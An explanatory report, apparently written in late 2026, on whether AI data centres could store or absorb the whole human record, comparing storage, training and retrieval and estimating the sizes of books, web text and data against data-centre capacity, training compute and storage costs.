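# Can AI data centres store and absorb all human knowledge?

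## What would it mean for a data centre to store or absorb human knowledge?

An AI data centre is a large building, or group of buildings, housing the computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best-known models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To make one, a company runs trillions of words through a program while a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the text well. Companies have already trained models on a large part of the public web, and their data centres are still growing. This raises the question of whether a data centre could eventually take in the whole human record, meaning everything people have set down in a lasting form, on paper or on disk, as text, images, sound, video or data.

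A data centre could take in human knowledge by storing it, absorbing it or looking it up. Storing a text means keeping an exact copy that someone can read back. Absorbing it means training a model on it, so that the model can recall or use what the text says from its parameters alone. Looking it up, which engineers call retrieval, means finding a stored document when someone asks a question and giving it to the model to read.

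### One fact, three ways

Suppose a history of a small parish, printed in 1893 in two hundred copies, mentions on page 212 that the church bell cracked in the frost of 1814. Storing that fact is easy, because someone only has to scan the book and save the file. In ten years, anyone who knows which file to open will still be able to read page 212 exactly as it was printed.

A data centre absorbs the book when a company trains a model on text that includes it. If a user later asks when the bell cracked, the model has no file to search. It may answer 1814 or give some other plausible year, because the book only slightly changed the model's numbers, which millions of other books and web pages also shaped.

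A model can look up an answer in a book it was never trained on. A search program finds the relevant page and adds it to the question, and the model uses that page to answer. This works only if someone has already stored the book and the search finds the right page.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the technique its usual name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and built a system that combines absorbed knowledge with lookup. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One small model converted each passage into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and the system picked the passages whose lists best matched the question's. A text generator with 400 million parameters then wrote the answer using those passages. On a standard set of factual questions, the system got 44.5% exactly right, against 34.5% for a model of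 11 billion parameters that answered without looking anything up. Both models are tiny by present standards, but the comparison shows how much retrieved text can help a small model.

The same experiments showed the generator using what it had absorbed. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the index and gave the generator only the words "The Sun", it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. A famous title like this appears in many texts, unlike the cracked bell, which appears in only one.

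The two kinds of memory also differ in upkeep. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field, that people can inspect, correct and delete what a system keeps outside its parameters, and can log where each item came from. If the parish historian got the year wrong, a librarian can fix the stored file in a minute. Anything inside the parameters, including that year, is hard to locate, and removing it may require retraining.

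Even when a prompt is long, the model looks up what is in it rather than absorbing it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains, with an admitted slight oversimplification, that a model holds information from training in its parameters and information from the prompt in its activations, the temporary values it calculates while reading. Those values do not alter the parameters. Some current models accept a million tokens of text at once, about 800,000 words or eight fairly long novels. That is ample for answering a question but a tiny fraction of the human record.

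### Bytes, and what they leave out

A bit is a binary digit, either 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough to store one letter of plain English text. Models read text as tokens, each of which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts a token at about 0.8 of an English word and 4 bytes of plain text. The table below uses these figures.

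| Unit | Bytes | Tokens of plain text | Novels of 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terabyte (TB) | 10¹² | 250 billion | 2 million |
| Petabyte (PB) | 10¹⁵ | 250 trillion | 2 billion |
| Exabyte (EB) | 10¹⁸ | 250 quadrillion | 2 trillion |
| Zettabyte (ZB) | 10²¹ | 250 quintillion | 2 quadrillion |

These averages vary between texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes training models on 96 gigabytes (0.096 terabytes) of web text containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 4.2 bytes and 0.7 words per token.

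Bytes measure data, meaning the digits that occupy a disk. Information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, is the reduction in a receiver's uncertainty, and one bit cuts that uncertainty in half. A second copy of a file therefore doubles the data but adds no information. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, calculate that a printed English word takes 44 bits as plain letters but only about 6.7 after the best compression, which removes whatever a reader could have predicted. This compression is lossless, meaning the original can be recovered exactly. Most common methods for compressing pictures and video are lossy, meaning they permanently discard detail that a viewer will not miss.

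Knowledge is, roughly, what allows someone to answer a question or do a job, and it has no agreed unit. The amount of knowledge in a recording can differ greatly from its size in bytes, as film shows. Hilbert and López estimate that one minute of television carries as much information, in Shannon's sense, as about 12 million written words. At that rate, a ninety-minute film matches a billion words, or more than 10,000 novels. Most of those bits describe visual details such as the fall of a curtain or the grain of a wall. Hilbert and López say that their measure does not address how valuable a bit is, and they note that a book often seems to convey its ideas almost as completely as a film does.

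An estimate of recorded knowledge in bytes depends heavily on how much of it is video and how much the files are compressed. Compression can change a file's size by orders of magnitude, which is partly why Villalobos and colleagues count in tokens. Any count also leaves out knowledge that people have never put into words.

### How training changes a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Given text such as "the bell cracked in the frost of", it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 50,000 or 150,000 entries. The training program then measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 6.9 if it was one in a thousand.

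The program then works backward through the calculation to find whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan and colleagues typically made 250,000 of these adjustments, one for about every half a million tokens.

This procedure makes a small change to parameters that serve every other text as well, rather than storing the text's sentences. The parish history will have made the model very slightly better at English, and perhaps at the style of Victorian clergymen, but the model won't have retained the date of the frost. There is also a limit to how much a model can retain, which researchers express in bits per parameter.

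Parameter counts need some care because most large models no longer use all their parameters at once. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the design, called mixture-of-experts, in which a gating function sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on its Kimi website in July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, it has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, so 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The card also lists a precision of about 4 bits per parameter, so the whole model takes up around 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard disk.

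### What the machines do

The characteristic chip of an AI data centre is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. Language models need the same sort of arithmetic, since running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's Rubin GPU performs 35 quadrillion FLOPs a second in training, at low precision.

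A chip that fast would be idle most of the time if it had to fetch its numbers from a disk. Each Rubin GPU therefore has 288 gigabytes of very fast memory. It can read this memory at 22 terabytes a second, which is enough to read all of it about 75 times a second. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 of these GPUs, with a total of 12 petabytes of fast memory.

By the table above, 12 petabytes would hold about 24 billion novels, but this memory is poorly suited to archiving them because it loses its contents when the power goes off. It is also needed for running the model. During training, it has to hold the parameters, extra copies of them that the training procedure needs, and intermediate results. When the model is answering users, it holds the parameters and the conversations in progress. Filling it with books would leave the GPUs no room to work. Archives belong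 on hard disks and flash drives, which are much slower but much cheaper per byte, and which keep their contents without power.

The rest of the building supports these two. Ordinary processors direct the work, switches connect the GPUs so that thousands of them can train one model together, and network cards and data processors move data between the racks and the disks. Other equipment provides power and cooling.

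### Two rules for training

The cost of absorbing text follows a simple formula. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its guess, which is 2 FLOP. The backward calculation costs about twice as much, another 4. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly estimate the total training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, such as those that grow with the length of the text the model reads at once.

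For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, on 33 trillion tokens. The training compute was therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would overstate the compute 33-fold. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt centre could do that much arithmetic in about four hours at its full rated speed for 8-bit numbers, though real training runs reach only part of that speed.

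The second rule concerns how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' results favoured a bigger model, implying that ten times the compute should go towards a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this rule, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed part of the disagreement to a training setting in the earlier work that understated how well short training runs could perform.

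They also tested the prediction at full scale. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. On a broad exam of academic subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. That was a single comparison, and all the runs used less than one full pass through the available text. Still, the ratio held up in a later reanalysis. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, refitted the results under three readings of them, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

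Together, the rules give C ≈ 120 × N², so the optimal use of a hundred times the compute is to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

Developers now deliberately go well past the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model on more text than is compute-optimal, known as overtraining, yields a model that is cheap to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *Open-weight models* that training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, when recent models were at about 20 times the 2022 optimum.

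The ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on which parameters are counted. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025, at 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per total parameter. For V4-Pro, the figures are about 670 and 21. Neither figure is exactly comparable with the ratio from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to models that use every parameter for every token. For a model of that kind with 49 billion parameters, their ratio implies about 1 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than thirty times as many.

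## How much recorded human knowledge is there?

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 130 terabytes of plain text. What share of the human record that represents depends on how the record is measured. Published estimates range from about one terabyte a year, for professional writing in the 1990s, to more than 200 zettabytes a year, for digital data of every kind in 2025. The second figure is about 200 billion times the first, mostly because the estimates cover different kinds of data.

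### Early estimates

*How Much Information Is There In the World?* (Lesk, 1997) estimates in two ways how much people write each year. For the first, Lesk started with the 38 million tons of writing and printing paper that the United States made each year, which he calculated could hold 8,000 terabytes of text. He assumed that half the pages had text on them and that the average sheet existed in 100 copies, which left 40 terabytes of new writing. For the second, he assumed that 40 million American "knowledge workers" each wrote a megabyte a year, which also gives 40 terabytes. Because the American economy was about a quarter of the world's, he multiplied by four to get a world total of 160 terabytes.

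The two methods agree partly by accident. Lesk's own figures of 220 pages per pound of paper and 5,000 bytes per page give more than 80,000 terabytes of text, so the paper method should have produced around 400 terabytes for the United States alone. His 160 terabytes is probably accurate only to within a factor of about ten. He thought about one terabyte of it was professional work, mainly 863,000 new books and the contents of 9,315 newspapers.

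Lesk also estimated that the Library of Congress's 20 million books would take up 20 terabytes, at a megabyte each, and its whole collection about 3,000 terabytes. Sound recordings accounted for nearly 2,000 terabytes of that total, and half a million films for another 500.

Peter Lyman and Hal Varian led a more systematic count at the University of California, Berkeley. Lyman and Varian (2000) covered 1999, and UC Berkeley's *How Much Information?* (2003) covered 2002. The researchers took production figures for paper, film, optical discs, and magnetic media such as tape and hard disks. They estimated how much of each medium held original material, then worked out how many bytes that material would fill in digital form. They estimated that about 5 exabytes of new information were stored in 2002.

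Paper accounted for only 1,634 terabytes of the 5 exabytes, or 0.03%, even with every page counted as a scanned image. Office documents made up 85% of the paper, and books took up just 39 terabytes. Videotape and digital camcorder cassettes accounted for nearly half of the total. Telephone calls would have added 17.3 exabytes if they had all been recorded.

### Counting works

In *Scan This Book!* (New York Times Magazine, 2006), Kevin Kelly wrote that people had published at least 32 million books since the days of Sumerian clay tablets, along with 750 million articles and essays, 25 million songs, 500 million images, 500,000 films, 3 million videos and television programmes, and 100 billion public web pages. He estimated that all of this would fit in 50 petabytes after compression, but didn't show how he reached that total. At a megabyte each, the books would take up less than a thousandth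 of it, though Kelly held that most of the world's expertise was still in books.

Four years later Google, which was scanning library books at the time, published a much higher count of 129,864,880 books. *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) describes how the company reached this figure. It started with almost a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries and other suppliers. Removing duplicates within each supplier's list left about 600 million. Software then compared ISBNs, titles, authors and publishers to group records of the same volume, which left 210 million. Finally, Google subtracted maps, recordings, microfilm and other items that are not books, as well as 16 million bound periodicals and government documents.

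The number looks exact only because Google had settled on a definition of a book. It counted each edition of *Hamlet* separately, and the hardback and paperback of the same novel as two books, but it counted several pamphlets in one library binding as one book. Weinberger (2010) objected in *How many books?* that any definition of a book is arbitrary, so the number cannot be determined. Counting editions separately may explain much of the difference between Google's 130 million and Kelly's 32 million, though Kelly did not say what he counted as a book.

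Either count is good enough for a rough estimate of the amount of text in books. If the average book has 100,000 words, 130 million books contain 13 trillion words. At 0.8 words per token and 4 bytes per token, that is about 16 trillion tokens, or 65 terabytes of plain text. Kelly's 32 million books would come to 4 trillion tokens, or 16 terabytes.

The assumed length seems about right. Villalobos and colleagues sampled 301 digital books, which averaged 587,000 characters each, or about 107,000 words. By their measurements, 130 million books would contain about 18 trillion tokens and take up 76 terabytes. The Berkeley researchers allowed a megabyte of plain text per book, which would double the 65 terabytes.

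Google's count is also old. Lyman and Varian cite 968,735 new titles for 1996. If publishers have only kept up that pace, they have added some 15 million books since 2010, which would raise the total by about 12%.

V4-Pro's training text was therefore about twice as long as all the world's books combined. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024) estimates that a person who reads a book a week reads perhaps 5 million words a year. At that rate, reading all those books would take 2.6 million years.

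### Storage capacity and the "datasphere"

Hilbert and López estimated how much information the world's devices could hold, whatever was on them. They used more than 1,100 sources to track 60 technologies for storing, sending and processing information from 1986 to 2007. The storage technologies included books, X-ray film, vinyl records, floppy disks and server hard drives. For each one, they multiplied the number of devices by the capacity of a single device, then converted the result into the bytes its contents would need after the best compression. World capacity grew from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 290 exabytes (2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes) in 2007, and they later revised the 2007 figure to 309 exabytes. They had no reliable statistics on how full the disks were, so their estimate counts an empty drive the same as a full one.

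The largest figures come from IDC, a market research company that publishes yearly estimates of its "Global DataSphere", the data that the world creates, captures, replicates and consumes in a year. A film that a million households stream would count roughly a million times. IDC put the total for 2018 at 33 zettabytes and forecast 175 for 2025. In *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026), gives a rate for 2025 of 6.9 petabytes a second, which comes to about 218 zettabytes over the year. He adds that only a tenth of the data is original.

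According to FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data*, the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020 but kept less than 2% of it into 2021. All the storage devices then in use could hold 6.7 zettabytes, about a tenth of the 2020 total. The amount of data created or copied in a year is therefore a poor measure of how much recorded knowledge there is.

### Why the estimates differ

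Copies account for much of the difference between the Berkeley totals and those of Hilbert and López. CDs and DVDs made up 10.5% of the world's storage capacity in 2000 in Hilbert and López's inventory, but only 0.002% of Berkeley's new information, because factories press many copies of the same album or movie. Film made up 0.64% of capacity and 7.7% of new information, since people mostly use it to record something for the first time.

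Separating originals from copies also requires guesswork. Lyman and Varian assumed that about 20% of the data on magnetic media was unique. The Berkeley estimate for hard disks in 2002 was 1,986,000 terabytes before such adjustments and 403,000 after. Hilbert and López doubt that anyone can clearly distinguish originals from copies, and ask whether a new rock song is original or a rearrangement of familiar chords.

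The format of a file can matter as much as the number of copies. Lyman and Varian calculate that one book takes 40 megabytes as a high-resolution scan, 8 megabytes after compression and 1 megabyte as plain text. Google's 130 million books would fill 5.2 petabytes as scans and 0.13 petabytes as text, but apart from the pictures, a reader would learn the same things from either.

Machines that record automatically add still more. IDC projected that connected devices would create 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, close to half of the 175 zettabytes it had forecast for data of every kind. Most of the device data would come from video devices such as surveillance cameras. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. They put the total stock of this data at roughly 10¹⁸ tokens, about a thousand times their estimates for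 text, images or video, but say that it is extremely repetitive and noisy.

### Counting the web in tokens

Counting tokens of text avoids most of these problems. Villalobos and colleagues made three estimates for the web, all of raw stocks, meaning totals before removing poor or repeated text.

The smallest estimate is for Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. It is 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 260 trillion. The archive has about 75 billion distinct web addresses, and the average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that gives 131 trillion tokens.

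Their estimate for the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, depends on the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured how often each appeared in a large sample of web pages. They then looked up how many results Google reported for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

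Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion because the researchers ran a simulation that varied all three numbers within their likely ranges and took the median. The interval runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Two problems could shift the estimate further. Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used, which would halve the estimate. English also makes up about 45% of Common Crawl but only 20% of the web by another count. If Common Crawl has missed that much text in other languages, the true total could be 2.25 times as large.

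For the whole web, including social media posts and other text that search engines cannot reach, they based their estimate on the number of users instead of the number of pages. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, assumed that the average user had always written at the same rate, and added up the years according to how many people were online in each. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. The constant rate is doubtful, since someone with a modem in 1995 probably wrote less online than someone with a smartphone does now, but there were few users in the early years, so the error has little effect on the total.

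Images and video have no natural size in tokens. Earlier research found that a picture carries at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while the programs that feed pictures to models often use hundreds of tokens for each one. Villalobos and colleagues used a middle value of 30 tokens per picture. Their total of 300 trillion tokens for images therefore represents ten trillion pictures, or a trillion a year for ten years. At 2 megabytes each, the size UC Berkeley gives for a high-resolution photograph, the files would fill 20 exabytes.

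For video, the researchers counted each second as one picture. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and the researchers divided ten years of uploads by YouTube's share of internet traffic, about 7%, to estimate the total. They report 1,350 trillion tokens, but their listed inputs give about 4,050 trillion, three times as much. Those inputs imply about 37 billion hours of video, which would take up 50 to 85 exabytes at the 1.3 to 2.25 gigabytes an hour that UC Berkeley allowed for television. They give no confidence interval for either images or video.

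The choice of 30 tokens a second matters far more than the arithmetic error. It equates a minute of video with about 1,400 words, whereas Hilbert and López's measure equates a minute of television with 12 million words. Villalobos and colleagues consider even 30 an upper bound if most of the useful content is in what people say, because nobody speaks faster than about 5 tokens a second. Text is similar in size to video by their measure, but a tiny fraction of it by Hilbert and López's.

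### The size of the record and its growth

The table below converts the main estimates into common units. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, and byte counts are for plain text unless the row covers other media. Web pages, including their code and scripts, are 10 to 20 times larger than the text they contain.

| Estimate | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writing in one year, 1990s | 250 billion | 1 TB |
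| All new writing in one year, 1990s | 40 trillion | 160 TB |
| All books, to 2010 | 16 trillion | 65 TB |
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion (100–260) | 520 TB |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion (130–2,100) | 2 PB |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 trillion (1,900–5,200) | 12 PB |
| Text uploaded in 2024 | 180–500 trillion | 0.7–2 PB |
| Images, ten years | 300 trillion | 20 EB |
| Online video, ten years | 1,350 trillion | 50–85 EB |
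| Published works of all kinds, to 2006 | – | 50 PB |
| New stored information in 2002 | – | 5 EB |
| World storage capacity in 2007 | – | 309 EB |
| Data created or copied in 2025 | – | 218 ZB |

All the books in the world hold about 3% as much text as the indexed web. Text of every kind is a tiny part of the world's data. The text that people uploaded in 2024 would make up one byte in every 100 million to 300 million of the 2025 datasphere.

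The 180 to 500 trillion tokens uploaded in 2024 equal 6 to 16% of the estimated stock for the whole web. The range is uncertain, largely because of private messages. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that Meta's messaging apps carry 165 trillion tokens a year, using 4.5 tokens a message. But the sample they cite averaged 5.66 words a message, or about 7 tokens by their own conversion, which would raise the total to about 260 trillion. Their rough figure for email, 625 trillion tokens a year, by itself exceeds the top of the range.

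The public web grows more slowly than people add to it because pages also disappear. Studies collected by Villalobos and colleagues found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year, and Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. The text on an average page has grown by 2 to 4% a year. From this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year. Their estimate of the whole web leaves out text written by AI models, though the amount is no longer negligible. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

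Data in general grows much faster than web text. UC Berkeley found that the amount of new information stored each year grew by about 30% a year between 1999 and 2002, and Hilbert and López found that storage capacity grew by 25% a year over two decades. Larini forecasts a flow of 17.1 petabytes a second in 2029, which implies growth of about 25% a year from 2025. At that rate, the yearly flow of data doubles in about three years. The text of the indexed web would take seven years to double, even at the fastest growth rate assumed.

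## How large are AI data centres, and could they hold a copy of the record?

The largest known AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, and Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor also use it. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2022. The table below compares Colossus 2 with its nearest rivals and with Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

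| Site | Main AI users | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Most of these figures are estimates made by outsiders. Epoch AI's researchers study satellite images, permits and company statements, and often work out a site's power from the number and type of its cooling units. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin is too wide to be sure which of the top two sites draws more power.

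More is known about Colossus 2 because its owner gave chip counts in a stock-market filing. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 GPUs were running by October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). By June 2026 the site had about 440,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.112 million H100s, and had cost $35.8 billion. That is about $81,000 per GPU, including its share of the buildings and cooling. Computing capacity has since grown by a third. If the number of GPUs and the total cost have grown in proportion, the site now has about 580,000 GPUs and has cost $47 billion. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 megawatts and a total cost of $58 billion in early 2027.

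Even Colossus 2 has only a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the worldwide total at 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* rates these at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has.

### How fast they are growing

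In August 2024, the largest AI data centre was a Google site in Nebraska with the computing capacity of 80,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since then, and four different sites have been the largest since June 2025. At that rate, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but the largest that Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so builders must already have started on any site of that size due to open in January 2028. The largest site's capacity will therefore probably grow more slowly over the next year, unless Epoch AI has missed a site or a company expands one faster than planned.

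Power capacity grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. The record for power capacity doubles about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The world's supply of AI chips is also growing more slowly than the largest site. Epoch AI reports that since 2024, each quarter's new chips have provided about 2.5 times as much computing power as those of a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023. The record for the largest site has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, so the largest site's share of the world's AI chips has been rising.

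Spending has risen along with capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

### The largest training runs

The compute that developers use to train leading language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The highest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data's charts of Epoch AI's figures. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for an earlier record holder, xAI's Grok 4, and almost 100 times the compute for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The true record could be higher, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate,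 including many of the newest leading ones.

Colossus 2 could do all of GPT-6 Astra's training arithmetic in less than four days at full rated speed, or in about 11 days at a third of that speed, which is more realistic for training. These times assume a full speed of about 2.9 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, which is Epoch AI's August rating of 2.2 × 10²¹ scaled up to the site's present size.

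Anthropic says it has trained leading models with much less compute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he credits rapid progress in training methods that get more out of the same compute. At its full rated speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten hours.

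*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov writes that he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models and has now halved his estimate of the chips they needed. He adds that, given the word "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

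Given these figures, the size of a data centre is a poor guide to the size of the models trained there. Companies also use their chips to run experiments and answer users, and several companies may share one site.

### What could slow the growth

Developers can use more compute by training each model for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and has accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. This can't continue for long, because a company that starts a run early is committed to the chips and algorithms available then, and could use better ones if it waited.

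The best length follows from how fast chips and algorithms improve. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips provide 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, so a given budget achieves about 4.05 times as much if the run starts a year later. For a run that must finish on a fixed date, lasting T years means starting T years earlier with weaker tools. Its result is then proportional to

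T ÷ 4.05ᵀ

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same median, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects leading developers to reach the limit around May 2027. If training times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

Companies could make up the difference by using more chips for each run. They already have to do this to some extent, because training compute is growing five-fold a year and new chip capacity only 2.5-fold, but they could still use many more. A company running its chips at a third of their rated speed would need about 180,000 H100-equivalents to complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra in three months. That is just over 1% of the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025, though most of the others were busy with other work or belonged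 to other companies.

Power may be harder to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading machines had doubled every year, and projected that the largest one in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site that Epoch AI now expects, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is almost exactly on the projected path, but reaching 9 gigawatts by June 2030 would take two more doublings in two years. SpaceXAI got power for Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, a location that Epoch AI suggests may have sped up approval.

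The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. But in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

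### The storage sum

Storing text requires hardly any of this equipment. The estimated 3,100 trillion tokens of text on the whole web would take up 12.4 petabytes, which would fit on about 410 30-terabyte hard disks. The upper end of the estimate's 95% interval, 5,200 trillion tokens, would need about 700 disks. Keeping three copies in case disks fail would triple these numbers.

The text would even fit in the GPUs' fast memory, although that memory needs constant power and a running model has to use it. At 192 gigabytes each, 100,000 GPUs have about 19 petabytes. A comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives 14 terabytes of fast memory for a 72-GPU rack of NVIDIA's GB200 processors and 20 terabytes for a 72-GPU rack of the newer GB300s. In June, Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GPUs of the older type and 330,000 of the newer, with a total of about 113 petabytes of fast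 memory, nine times the size of all the text on the web.

Keeping the code and scripts of web pages as well would increase the size of the indexed web from 2 petabytes to between 20 and 40 petabytes, or roughly 700 to 1,400 disks. Photographs and video would take up far more space.

The table below prices one copy of the record at each size estimated earlier. It uses the $0.39 per gigabyte that businesses paid for external storage systems in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights*.

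| What to store | Size | 30 TB disks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All books to 2010, as plain text | 65 TB | 3 | $25,000 |
| All books to 2010, as compressed scans | 1 PB | 35 | $400,000 |
| Text of the whole web | 12.4 PB | 410 | $4.8 million |
| Published works of all kinds, to 2006 | 50 PB | 1,700 | $20 million |
| Online images, ten years | 20 EB | 670,000 | $7.8 billion |
| Online video, ten years | 50–85 EB | 1.7–2.8 million | $20–33 billion |
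| All data created or copied in 2025 | 218 ZB | 7.3 billion | $85 trillion |

A copy of all the web's text would cost about one ten-thousandth as much as the Colossus 2 data centre. A copy of ten years of online video would cost roughly half as much as Colossus 2 and would need millions of disks that an AI company has no other reason to buy.

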